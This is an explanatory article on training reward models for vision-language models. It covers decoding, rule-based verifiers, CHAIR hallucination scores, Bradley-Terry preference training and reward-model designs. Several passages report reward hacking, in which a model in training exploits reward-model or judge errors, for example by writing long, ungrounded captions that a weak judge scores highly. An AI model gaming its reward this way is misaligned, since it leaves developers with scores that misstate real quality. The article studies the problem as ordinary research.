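# Training reward models for vision-language models when open-ended answers cannot be checked automatically

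## What is a vision-language model, and how can its answers be scored?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text as output. Many research papers call it a "multimodal large language model". A VLM can, for example, answer a question about a chart with a number or describe a photograph in a paragraph. Developers improve VLMs partly by scoring their answers. A program can easily score the number read off a chart by comparing it with the correct one. A photograph has no single correct description, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two descriptions a person would prefer. They then use the reward model's score instead of comparing the description with a correct answer.

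### From a picture to a text, one token at a time

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides a VLM into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the picture into a list of vectors, a language model that produces text, and a connection that makes the vectors available to the language model. The encoder usually starts by cutting the picture into small squares called patches. Gemma 3, an open Google model used in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026), cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. It then pools neighbouring patches to give the language model 256 vectors, or "visual tokens". Software also splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector. The language model receives the picture and text vectors as one long sequence.

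Only text comes out. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y_0,\dots,y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(y_i \mid v, x, y_0,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $x$ for the tokens of the prompt and $y_i$ for a token of the answer. The model generates the answer in a loop, which *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) sets out step by step. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The loop stops when the chosen token is a special end marker or when the text reaches a length limit.

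The model does not go back and correct earlier tokens in this loop, and each later token depends on the earlier ones as well as on the picture, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the answer. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the open model LLaVA-1.5 describes a photograph of an otter and two frisbees. The description begins with a brown bear, and the following sentences continue to describe the bear, which by the end "appears to be curious about the frisbees".

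The output depends heavily on how the software picks each token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so the same picture and prompt give the same text each time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a value below 1 favours the most likely tokens more strongly and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Mañas and colleagues sampled from LLaVA-1.5 at a temperature of 1.0 and from two newer models at 0.2.

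Sampling quickly produces different answers to the same prompt, even from a fairly confident model. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps. The chance that a sampled answer uses the most likely token at every step is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. Almost every sample will depart from that sequence somewhere, and the first departure changes the probabilities of all later tokens. One prompt can therefore yield many different answers, some better than others, and the problem is to tell which are better.

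### Where a score can come from

A *verifier* is a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer is correct. *DARL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, defines a rule-based verifier as a function $v: \mathcal{A} \to \{0,1\}$ that maps a final answer to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, gives examples such as comparing a mathematical result with the answer key, running a program's tests, and checking whether a box drawn around an object overlaps the true box. A rule-based verifier gives the same answer the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and doesn't raise the score for flattery.

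Comparing an answer with the reference answer may still require a neural network. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLM that the company StepFun trained using a large language model to compare answers to general visual questions with reference answers, because simple string matching fails when two correct answers differ in format. The language model still counts as a verifier because it has a known right answer to compare with, but it can make mistakes.

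When no right answer exists, scoring relies on *human judgement*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish by two chatbots. A reader can prefer one, but neither is correct in the way that the name of a president is correct. For images, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, had people rank eight models' answers to each of 240 prompts with pictures. People also contradict one another. In the same project's larger collection of about 94,000 pairwise judgements of answers to questions about videos, the preferences included cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A). To get consistent rankings, the team had to delete about 22% of the links in its combined graph of preferences.

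A *reward model* is trained to predict such judgements. In the most common design, it takes the image, the prompt and one answer, and outputs a single number as its score. It is trained on preference pairs, each made of two answers to the same image and prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training adjusts the model to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, usually using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred over the other.

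Reward models stand in for human annotators because training requires so many scores. StepFun's preference training ran for 300 rounds, each with 512 prompts and 8 sampled answers per prompt. No team of annotators could have scored all of these answers, about 1.2 million, while the training was running. But a reward model only approximates the judgements it is based on, and *What Broke & Why* warns that a model in training can exploit errors in the approximation, raising its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

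StepFun trained the same VLM with both kinds of automatic score, first for 600 rounds against verifiers and then on preferences. Some evidence suggests that verifiers alone would not have been enough. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared the two in text-only models and measured the quality of open-ended answers with AlpacaEval 2, which reports how often a model's answers win against a fixed competitor's. With a verifier, models trained on mathematics prompts scored 29.9 and those trained on broader prompts from the web scored 35.1. With a reward model, the scores were 34.3 and 47.8, and training on chat prompts raised the score to 61.2. The kind of score used in training mattered little for mathematics prompts but a good deal for prompts that left room for answers to differ in more than the final result. However, these models did not handle images, and the judge in AlpacaEval 2 is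 itself a language model, so part of the gain may only reflect similar preferences in the reward model and the judge.

### What a score is for

Developers can use scores to change the base model, which is the VLM that produces the answers, or to choose among its answers without changing the model.

Two methods of adjusting the base model's weights are common. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

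The simplest way of picking is *best-of-N*. The software samples $N$ complete answers to the same image and prompt, has the reward model score each of them, and returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

In this formula, $x$ covers both the image and the prompt, and $r$ is the reward model. Lambert stresses that the procedure does not modify the underlying model. Mañas and colleagues call the procedure "best-of-k" and treat "rejection sampling" as a synonym, whereas Lambert uses "rejection sampling" only when developers go on to train the model on the selected answers.

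Best-of-N can only return an answer that the base model has generated. If one sampled caption in ten is error-free and the samples are independent, the probability of getting at least one error-free caption is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%, with 10 samples and about 96% with 30. Generating $N$ samples takes $N$ times as much compute as generating one. These probabilities are upper bounds on how often best-of-N returns an error-free caption, because the reward model must also give such a caption the top score.

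A reward model can also score pieces of an answer while the base model is still generating it, and the base model then continues from the highest-scoring piece. Using scores to choose among whole answers or parts of them is called guided decoding.

### Counting wrong objects and missing ones

A *hallucination* is a statement in the answer that the image does not support. It may concern a colour, a number or a position, but most measurements are of objects, since those are the easiest to count automatically. *Object precision* is the share of the objects mentioned in a caption that are in the image, and *object recall* is the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions.

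The usual yardstick for the first is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It works on MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects of 80 types. A program reduces each word of a caption to the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. Then it checks the resulting objects against those known to be in the picture. The known objects come from the labels and also from captions that people wrote for the same photograph, because either source alone led to false alarms. There are two versions:

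$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower scores are better for both CHAIR-i and CHAIR-s, and CHAIR-i is one minus object precision. Rohrbach and colleagues discuss a caption that describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is wrong, so CHAIR-i is 0.33, and the caption counts in full towards CHAIR-s because it contains an error.

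A hypothetical photograph of a kitchen shows eight objects: a person, a table, a chair, a cup, a bowl, a knife, an oven and a refrigerator. The first caption reads "A person stands at a table with a cup, a bowl and a fork." It mentions five objects, but the fork is not in the photograph, so CHAIR-i is 1/5, or 20%. The other four are in the photograph, so recall is 4/8, or 50%. The table compares this caption with a shorter and a longer one for the same photograph.

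| Caption | Mentioned | Absent from the image | CHAIR-i | Recall | Counts towards CHAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A person stands at a table." | 2 | 0 | 0% | 2/8 = 25% | no |
| "A person stands at a table with a cup, a bowl and a fork." | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4/8 = 50% | yes |
| "A person stands at a table with a cup, a bowl, a knife and a fork, near a chair, an oven, a sink and a microwave." | 10 | 3 | 30% | 7/8 = 87.5% | yes |

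The shortest caption has a perfect CHAIR score but leaves out three quarters of the picture. Rewarding a model only for low CHAIR would therefore encourage it to write less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall alongside CHAIR to guard against improvements that come from leaving content out.

CHAIR-s is especially sensitive to length. If every mentioned object had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with five objects would contain an error 23% of the time, and one with ten objects 40% of the time. Captions have become much longer since 2018, so old and new scores are hard to compare, and a higher score does not necessarily mean that models have become worse at recognising objects. The captioning systems of 2018 wrote a single sentence, and 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions on the standard test set included a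 wrong object. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, requests a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. In tests by Mañas and colleagues, 49% of LLaVA-1.5's detailed captions contained at least one wrong object under greedy decoding.

Caption length is not the only factor, though. Mañas and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-Vision, a newer model whose developers had already trained it on human preferences. Its captions were about as long on average as LLaVA-1.5's, but its CHAIR-i was far lower (5.8% against 15.1%) and its recall was also lower (71% against 81%). The researchers suggest that preference and safety training may have made its output more conservative. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the two models differ in many ways and the prompts were not identical.

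Which of the two models writes better captions depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that captions are summaries and aren't expected to list everything in the scene. They cite a study of visually impaired people who used automatic captions, some of whom cared more about correctness and others more about coverage.

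## Why can no program check an open-ended answer about an image?

A program can verify a mathematics solution without understanding it, by comparing the final answer with an answer key. It can check answers to many questions about images the same way, but not descriptions of images. Better software for comparing texts would solve only part of this problem.

### Extract, compare, return 1 or 0

Training a model against such a check goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *ASTERISM* (2026), the language-model project Tülu 3 coined the name and applied the method to mathematics and instruction following. Other researchers have since extended it to questions with images. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, set out the image version. The input is an image $v$ and a question $q$, and the training data also contain the correct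 answer $a^*$. The model writes a response $y = [z, a]$, in which $z$ is its reasoning and $a$ is its final answer, enclosed in a marked box so that software can find it. The reward is

$$r_{\text{ver}}(y) = \mathbb{I}[\text{Verify}(a, a^*) = 1]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The image $v$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Whoever wrote down $a^*$ had already looked at the picture, so the program only has to compare two short answers.

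A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns these ones and zeros into a training signal by comparing several answers to the same question. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, give the rule for the "advantage" of answer $i$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all answers sampled for that question. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question because no answer scores above or below the mean.

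The check suits any image task with a short answer that someone can fix in advance:

| Task | Form of the answer | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | a letter | the letter with that of the correct option |
| Counting, or reading a value off a chart | a number | the two numbers |
| Reading a sign or a label | a short text | the characters with those in the reference |
| Locating an object | a box | the overlap with the true box |
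| Pointing at an object | coordinates | the distance from the true point |

Some of these checks give partial credit. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores both numbers and object locations without a trained model. Numbers must match exactly after the program removes commas and percentage signs, but the reward for locating objects is a weighted sum based on intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a single object, a readable answer earns 0.1, an IoU of at least 0.5 earns another 0.4, an IoU of at least 0.75 earns 0.3 more, and 0.2 times the IoU is added. A box with an IoU of 0.6 therefore scores 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.62.

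Even on tasks that suit it, the check covers only the final answer. Jia and colleagues show a response whose reasoning arrives at −11 but whose boxed answer is 10. It earns full reward because 10 matches the answer key. In their tests, RLVR raised the average accuracy of a VLM with 7 billion parameters from 49.0% to 53.6% on five benchmarks. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their own reasoning, as judged by another model, was almost unchanged (47.3% before, 47.4% after). Lu and colleagues note that a model can also misread the image and still reach the right answer by relying on patterns in language.

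A developer who only needs the right number from a chart may be able to accept this. But a description has no final answer to extract, because the reader uses all of the text.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Mañas and colleagues contrast images with mathematics and coding, and write that "there are no automatic verifiers for the open-ended responses generated by MLLMs". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar point in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*, which introduced VisVM, a model that scores captions sentence by sentence. They wrote that tasks such as descriptive captioning "lack clear outcome measures". The statement by Mañas and colleagues is slightly too strong if taken literally, because CHAIR does check captions automatically, though only for photographs that people have already labelled and only for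 80 types of object. Neither paper discusses at length why no more general check exists, but there are several reasons.

One reason is that a photograph has many correct descriptions and no standard one. For a photograph of a kitchen, "A person stands at a table with a cup and a bowl" and "Someone is getting breakfast ready" may both be right, though they share few words. An exact comparison with either would reject the other. Mathematical answers also vary in form, but a program can convert 1/2 and 0.5 to the same number, and no such conversion exists for paragraphs. Under exact matching, practically every sampled caption would score 0, so the model would learn nothing under GRPO. Counting shared words instead can miss errors. Adding "and a fork" to a correct caption changes very few words, so the score stays high even if there is no fork.

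Even short questions about images need careful wording to have a single correct answer. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In a pilot, many apparent errors of perception turned out to come from vague questions, which didn't specify, for example, whether to count objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture, or whether to count shoes singly or in pairs. The team rewrote questions until independent annotators read them the same way. They kept a question only if three annotators all solved it and it had a unique answer that the image alone supported and nobody could infer from the wording. The prompt "Describe this image" leaves such choices to the writer, so descriptions can differ and still be correct.

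Another difficulty is that the program has to check the answer against pixels. Checking a solution in mathematics is often much easier than finding it. For example, a program can substitute a proposed value into an equation without knowing how to solve the equation. But to check that a cup stands to the left of a bowl, a program has to find both objects in the image, which is most of the work of describing them. A colour image of 896 by 896 pixels consists of about 2.4 million numbers, with no labels for the objects it shows. Identifying those objects takes a trained recognition model, and such models make mistakes. The object detector that Mañas and colleagues use to estimate recall found only 56% of the labelled objects in MSCOCO photographs.

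People can do this work in advance by annotating the image, but annotations list only some of what is visible. The 80 object types of MSCOCO include cups and ovens but not curtains or windows. If a caption mentions a curtain, CHAIR ignores the word, so an invented curtain goes unpenalized. A stricter program could treat every unlisted object as an error, but it would also penalize correct mentions of real curtains. The same problem is larger for colours, positions and actions. A caption can name all the objects correctly and still put the cup in the wrong person's hand.

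Machine annotation can lengthen the list. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes using it to build data on locating objects. An earlier VLM proposed objects in unlabelled images, detectors and the same VLM drew boxes around them, and a filter removed low-confidence annotations. The remaining boxes may still contain the models' mistakes, and the list is most likely to miss objects that are hard for models to recognise. A verifier built on such a list would be weakest on those objects, where checking matters most.

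Longer lists of possible errors would still not reveal omissions. Suppose a blind pedestrian asks a VLM what is ahead. The answer correctly reports the shop fronts, the parked bicycles and the wet pavement, but leaves out the car turning into the crossing. Checking each sentence would find no error. To detect the omission, a program would need a list of everything in the scene and a rule for what deserves a mention. Object recall is a rough substitute where annotators have listed the objects, but it gives a parked bicycle the same weight as an oncoming car. Omissions are not rare either, as Wang and colleagues note that VLMs often neglect the less conspicuous regions of an image.

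Finally, some qualities of an answer have no fixed standard. Someone might send photographs of a flat and ask whether anything should worry a tenant. One answer starts with the damp patch on the ceiling, while another lists the furniture and only mentions the patch in its sixth sentence. Both are accurate, but most readers would prefer the first. Judging which of two answers is more relevant is much easier than deciding how relevant an answer must be to count as "correct".

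An experiment by Jia and colleagues gives some evidence that comparing is easier than grading. During training, a language model judged the reasoning in the responses. The share of test answers that were both correct and consistent was 52.3% when the judge graded each response separately, and 54.7% when it ranked the correct responses to the same question side by side. The difference is modest, and part of it may come from the fact that only the separate grading included wrong answers. The test questions also had definite answers, so the result applies to free descriptions only by analogy.

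### Could a stronger VLM do the checking?

A more capable VLM could look at the picture and check the description, and the models of late 2026 make this more plausible than it used to be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A single human rater was right 90.8% of the time on the prompts used to build the rest of the test.

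The models' remaining errors would add up over a long description. Each prompt in the test belongs to a family of four close variants, and the strictest measure requires a model to answer all four correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models averaged 85.8% on it. For the families that test vision most directly, the nine best models ranged from 62.4% to 90.2%. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misperceiving the image, most often from misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) or from miscounting (23%). Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring cause. Descriptions commonly include positions, counts and partly hidden objects, and a long description includes many of them. If a VLM judged each statement correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would judge all the statements in a 20-statement description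 correctly only 67% of the time.

Giving the checker more time to reason helps only a little on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the strictest measure rose by 3.1 percentage points on vision tasks, compared with 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks.

The overlap between different models' errors may be a bigger obstacle. A checker is most useful when it is right where the base model is wrong. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. People tend to fail on different tasks. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. The team wrote the questions to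 make models fail, which may exaggerate the contrast, but the result still suggests that a human annotator will catch some errors that a second VLM would repeat.

None of these figures measures how often a VLM errs when checking ordinary captions. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and they did not allow tools, so a checker that can crop and enlarge the image might do better. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on a single try in *Humanity's First Exam* but only 65.6% in the test by Su and colleagues, where one success in three tries was enough. It scored 27.5% on that test's counting questions, the best result of eight models. Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so their scores are better evidence of where perception still fails than of how often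 it fails.

*CapRL++* (2026) reports that a VLM with 3 billion parameters wrote worse captions after it was trained with rewards from a judge model of about the same size. It found that such judges may favour captions that are too short, and that a model in training can also learn to write long passages that have little basis in the image but that the judge scores highly. This is evidence against using a weak judge, but it doesn't show how a much stronger one would do.

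The objection is partly right. Answering a question such as "Is there a fork on the table?" is easier than writing a whole description, and a strong VLM will usually get it right, so it can catch many invented objects. But it still has no fixed list of what a description should include. When it gives an overall score without a reference, it is making the same kind of judgement as a reward model, with errors that training can exploit. The developer of the strongest VLM also has no stronger model to use as a checker.

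### How developers divide the work

Developers of current VLMs check answers with rules where they can and with models elsewhere. How many answers rules can check depends on the material. *StructVRM* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that about 63% of the questions in a collection of real exams were verifiable, such as multiple-choice questions and blanks with a single answer. The other 37% included blanks with several parts, complex reasoning and subjective questions. All of them came with reference answers, so ByteDance trained a model to compare each part of a response with the reference, and it agreed with human experts 96.8% of the time. Because the model was comparing two texts, that figure does not show how well a model can check a text against an image.

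A VLM performs worse when its training uses one rule to score every type of task. In *Vero* (2026), a VLM trained with a single verifier designed for mathematics averaged 51.8 across several categories of visual task, compared with 57.2 when the reward was chosen to fit each type of task. The largest gain was in captioning and instruction following.

Alibaba trained its open Qwen3-VL models in two phases of reinforcement learning. The first used mathematics, coding, logical reasoning, visual puzzles and locating objects in images, all set up so that answers could be checked by rules or by running code. The team collected about 30,000 such problems. It discarded image questions that a preliminary model got wrong in all 16 attempts, and later removed those that the model in training got right more than 90% of the time.

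The second phase covered a wider range of tasks, including captioning, general questions about images, reading text and telling the time from clocks. Rules still checked whether an answer had the requested format and followed explicit instructions. For answers that rules could not handle, Alibaba used two existing models as judges, the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct and the language model Qwen3, which compared each response with a reference. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes rules as precise and hard to exploit, and judges as less likely to reject a valid answer because of unusual wording. But reference captions have gaps, like any other annotation, so a judge that reads only text cannot verify whether a detail missing from the reference is correct or invented.

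The team already preferred checkable material before reinforcement learning. When it selected examples for an earlier training stage, it used a VLM to discard requests that were "not readily verifiable", then used reward models to rate the answers to the remaining requests for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness.

A single request can also combine parts that a program can check with parts that it can't. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, call many vision-language tasks "partially verifiable" and mark each answer against separate criteria. A program checks some of the criteria, and a language model judges the rest.

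When there is no reference answer to compare with, developers use preferences. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's text-only models, lists three sources of reward: rules, a model that compares the response with a reference answer, and, for requests without a reference, a reward model trained on human preferences. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* describes a similar division for StepFun's VLM. For open-ended tasks, StepFun used a reward model that compares responses in pairs, together with a set of fixed constraints.

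## How does a model learn to score answers from comparisons?

A preference pair shows which answer someone preferred but not by how much, whereas best-of-N and reinforcement learning need a score for every answer. Most reward models learn these scores from comparisons using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a positive strength, and a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. A caption of strength 3 beats a caption of strength 1 three times out of four. The output of a neural network can be negative, so the score $r$ stands for the logarithm of the strength. For an image and prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the probability of the recorded choice is

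$$P = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The middle step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_c)}$. The result is the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns any number into a probability.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a quantity to minimise. The loss for one pair is therefore

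$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen caption a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the preference probability is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$ and the loss is $-\log 0.82 = 0.20$. With the scores reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

Differentiating the loss shows that each pair pushes the two scores apart with strength $1-P$, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the reversed one. Training therefore responds mostly to the pairs that the model gets wrong, including pairs with a wrong label. When two answers are nearly tied, the label is close to random, and *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Chris and colleagues, 2025) left such pairs out of its training data because they make the ranking ambiguous.

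Giving each answer a single score also rules out cycles. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, so no set of scores can reproduce the cycles in the video judgements that Yang and colleagues collected.

### Why scores from two prompts are not comparable

Suppose a second model gives the same two captions 102.0 and 100.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss are exactly the same as before. The added constant can even be a different one, $c(x)$, for every prompt:

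$$\big[r(x,y_c)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_r)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

No amount of comparison data can determine $c(x)$, because both answers in a pair share the same image and prompt. A caption that scores 2.0 for a photograph of a kitchen therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores −3.0 for a photograph of a street. Score differences are meaningful within a prompt, where a gap of 1.5 always means an 82% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

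Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so the constant doesn't affect which answer it picks. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the constant. A fixed threshold, such as discarding every caption that scores below zero, is riskier.

Some developers use absolute scores anyway. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used low scores to find faulty examples in training data. A description of a city at night that contained a hallucination scored −5.82, and an answer unrelated to its image scored −3.23. This works to some extent because a single network computes all the scores, so the constants are not arbitrary in practice. But the team also found that average scores differed between general questions, images full of text and reasoning tasks, so one threshold for all three would discard too much of one kind and too little of another.

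In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the constant by adding a penalty on $(r_c+r_r)^2$, the squared sum of the two scores, which pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. Accuracy fell as they raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1, so they left it out. Even if the penalty had worked, it would not have made scores comparable across prompts, because it pulls a pair of excellent captions towards the same midpoint as a pair of terrible ones.

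### A number in place of the next word

*MSRL* (2026) divides reward models for images into two types. Discriminative models output a score directly, while generative models write their verdict as text.

A discriminative reward model starts as an ordinary VLM. It processes the image, the prompt and one finished answer in a single pass. For every token, it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. A VLM's last layer normally uses the hidden state to predict the next token. Developers replace this layer with a small "head" that turns the hidden state into one number, the answer's score. To train the model, they run the chosen and the rejected answer through it separately and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the two scores.

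Skywork-VL Reward uses the hidden state of the answer's last token, which depends on the whole answer. Zang and colleagues' IXC-2.5-Reward averages the hidden states of all tokens. The choice seems to matter little. When Yang and colleagues tried both in their own reward model, it picked the better answer 64.8% of the time with the last token and 64.6% with the mean, averaged across six benchmarks.

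The shape of the head may matter more. Zhang and colleagues compared seven versions for BaseReward, with these accuracies on two of the benchmarks:

| Head | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| 2 layers, no activation function | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 layers, tanh | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| 2 layers, SiLU | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| 3 layers, SiLU | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| 4 layers, SiLU | 69.1% | 88.2% |
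| 5 layers, SiLU | 73.5% | 88.8% |

SiLU and tanh are activation functions, which apply a nonlinear change to one layer's output before it enters the next. The team chose two layers with SiLU, which beat a single layer by only 0.8 points on average in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Some of the differences are probably noise. Two layers without an activation function can't compute anything that one layer can't, yet they scored 2.9 points higher than one layer on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. That benchmark has only 170 pairs, so the gap is five pairs.

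A larger base model helps only slightly. BaseReward's average on the image benchmarks was 77.9% with a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, 80.2% with 7 billion and 81.1% with 32 billion. The small difference makes it easier to use a smaller model for guided decoding, where the scorer has to run often.

If a reward model outputs only a single score, a developer cannot tell whether a caption lost points for mentioning a fork that isn't in the image or for its style. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a model that first selects which dimensions of quality matter for the input and then combines the scores for them. Generative reward models provide more detail but require more computation.

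### A verdict in writing

The simplest generative model receives the image, the prompt and two answers, and writes "1" or "2" to indicate the better answer. Training raises the probability of the correct token. If the model can write only these two tokens and gives them raw scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of "1" is $\sigma(z_1-z_2)$. This has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but each raw score depends on both answers, so neither is a score for one answer alone.

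*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang et al., 2025) trains one model both to compare two answers and to rate a single one. The model, UnifiedReward, learned from about 236,000 examples of both kinds, covering descriptions of pictures and videos as well as computer-generated pictures and videos. The team kept the sources' different rating scales and named the criteria in the instructions. The model uses both skills to select training data. It splits $N$ answers to a prompt into $N/2$ pairs and picks a winner in each. Then it rates all $N$ answers, and the highest-rated winner and the lowest-rated loser become a preference pair for DPO.

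Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, had their model reason before giving a verdict. The prompt asks for a side-by-side analysis of the two answers and then a 1 or a 2, with no ties allowed. Although the answers are open-ended, the choice between them has an answer key, namely the preference in the data. The team could therefore train the judge by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward:

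$$R = R_{\text{result}} \times (1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Each term on the right is 1 or 0. A response in the required format receives 2.0 if its verdict is correct and agrees with its analysis, 1.5 if the verdict is correct but contradicts the analysis, and 0.5 if the verdict is wrong. The team added the consistency term, which a second VLM checks, because the model's analysis sometimes favored the second answer but its verdict was "1". Rewarding only the verdict had reinforced such contradictions whenever the verdict was correct.

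Training was also unstable because guessing between two labels is easy, so most verdicts soon became correct and a single wrong one could dominate the update. In a batch with 255 correct verdicts and one wrong one, the wrong verdict gets an advantage of about −16. With a standard algorithm, training collapsed after about 150 steps and the model wrote garbled text. To prevent this, the team discarded all advantages beyond ±3 and limited how far a token's probability could move in the calculation.

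R1-Reward is more accurate when it judges the same pair of answers several times and the most common verdict is its final answer. On VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose from 71.9% with one verdict to 76.5% with 15.

MM-RLHF-Reward, described in *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), writes a critique of an answer, and a scoring head then computes a score from the image, prompt, answer and critique. The training loss adds a loss for predicting the words of a reference critique to the Bradley-Terry loss on the scores. The head receives reference critiques during training but the model's own critiques in use.

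The critiques seem to help. Without them, the model ranked all the answers correctly for 50% of prompts. Training on human annotators' short comments raised this to 57%, and training on the same comments after GPT-4o had expanded them raised it to 67%. When the model received human critiques during the test, it reached 87%, but the people who wrote those critiques had also ranked the answers, so the critiques may have revealed the ranking. The test covered only about 50 prompts. Unlike R1-Reward, the model did not improve when the team averaged the scores from several critiques, because an occasional bad critique pulled the average down.

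The evidence on which design judges best is contradictory. The *R1-Reward* paper reports that a discriminative model performed poorly when trained on the same 200,000 pairs as R1-Reward. The *BaseReward* paper, which has the same first author, compared the designs using essentially the same pairs and the same base model. On VL-RewardBench, its discriminative model scored 75.6%, compared with 71.4% for R1-Reward and 62.8% for a model that writes critiques. GPT-4o had written the critiques for this comparison, which may have put the critique-writing model at a disadvantage.

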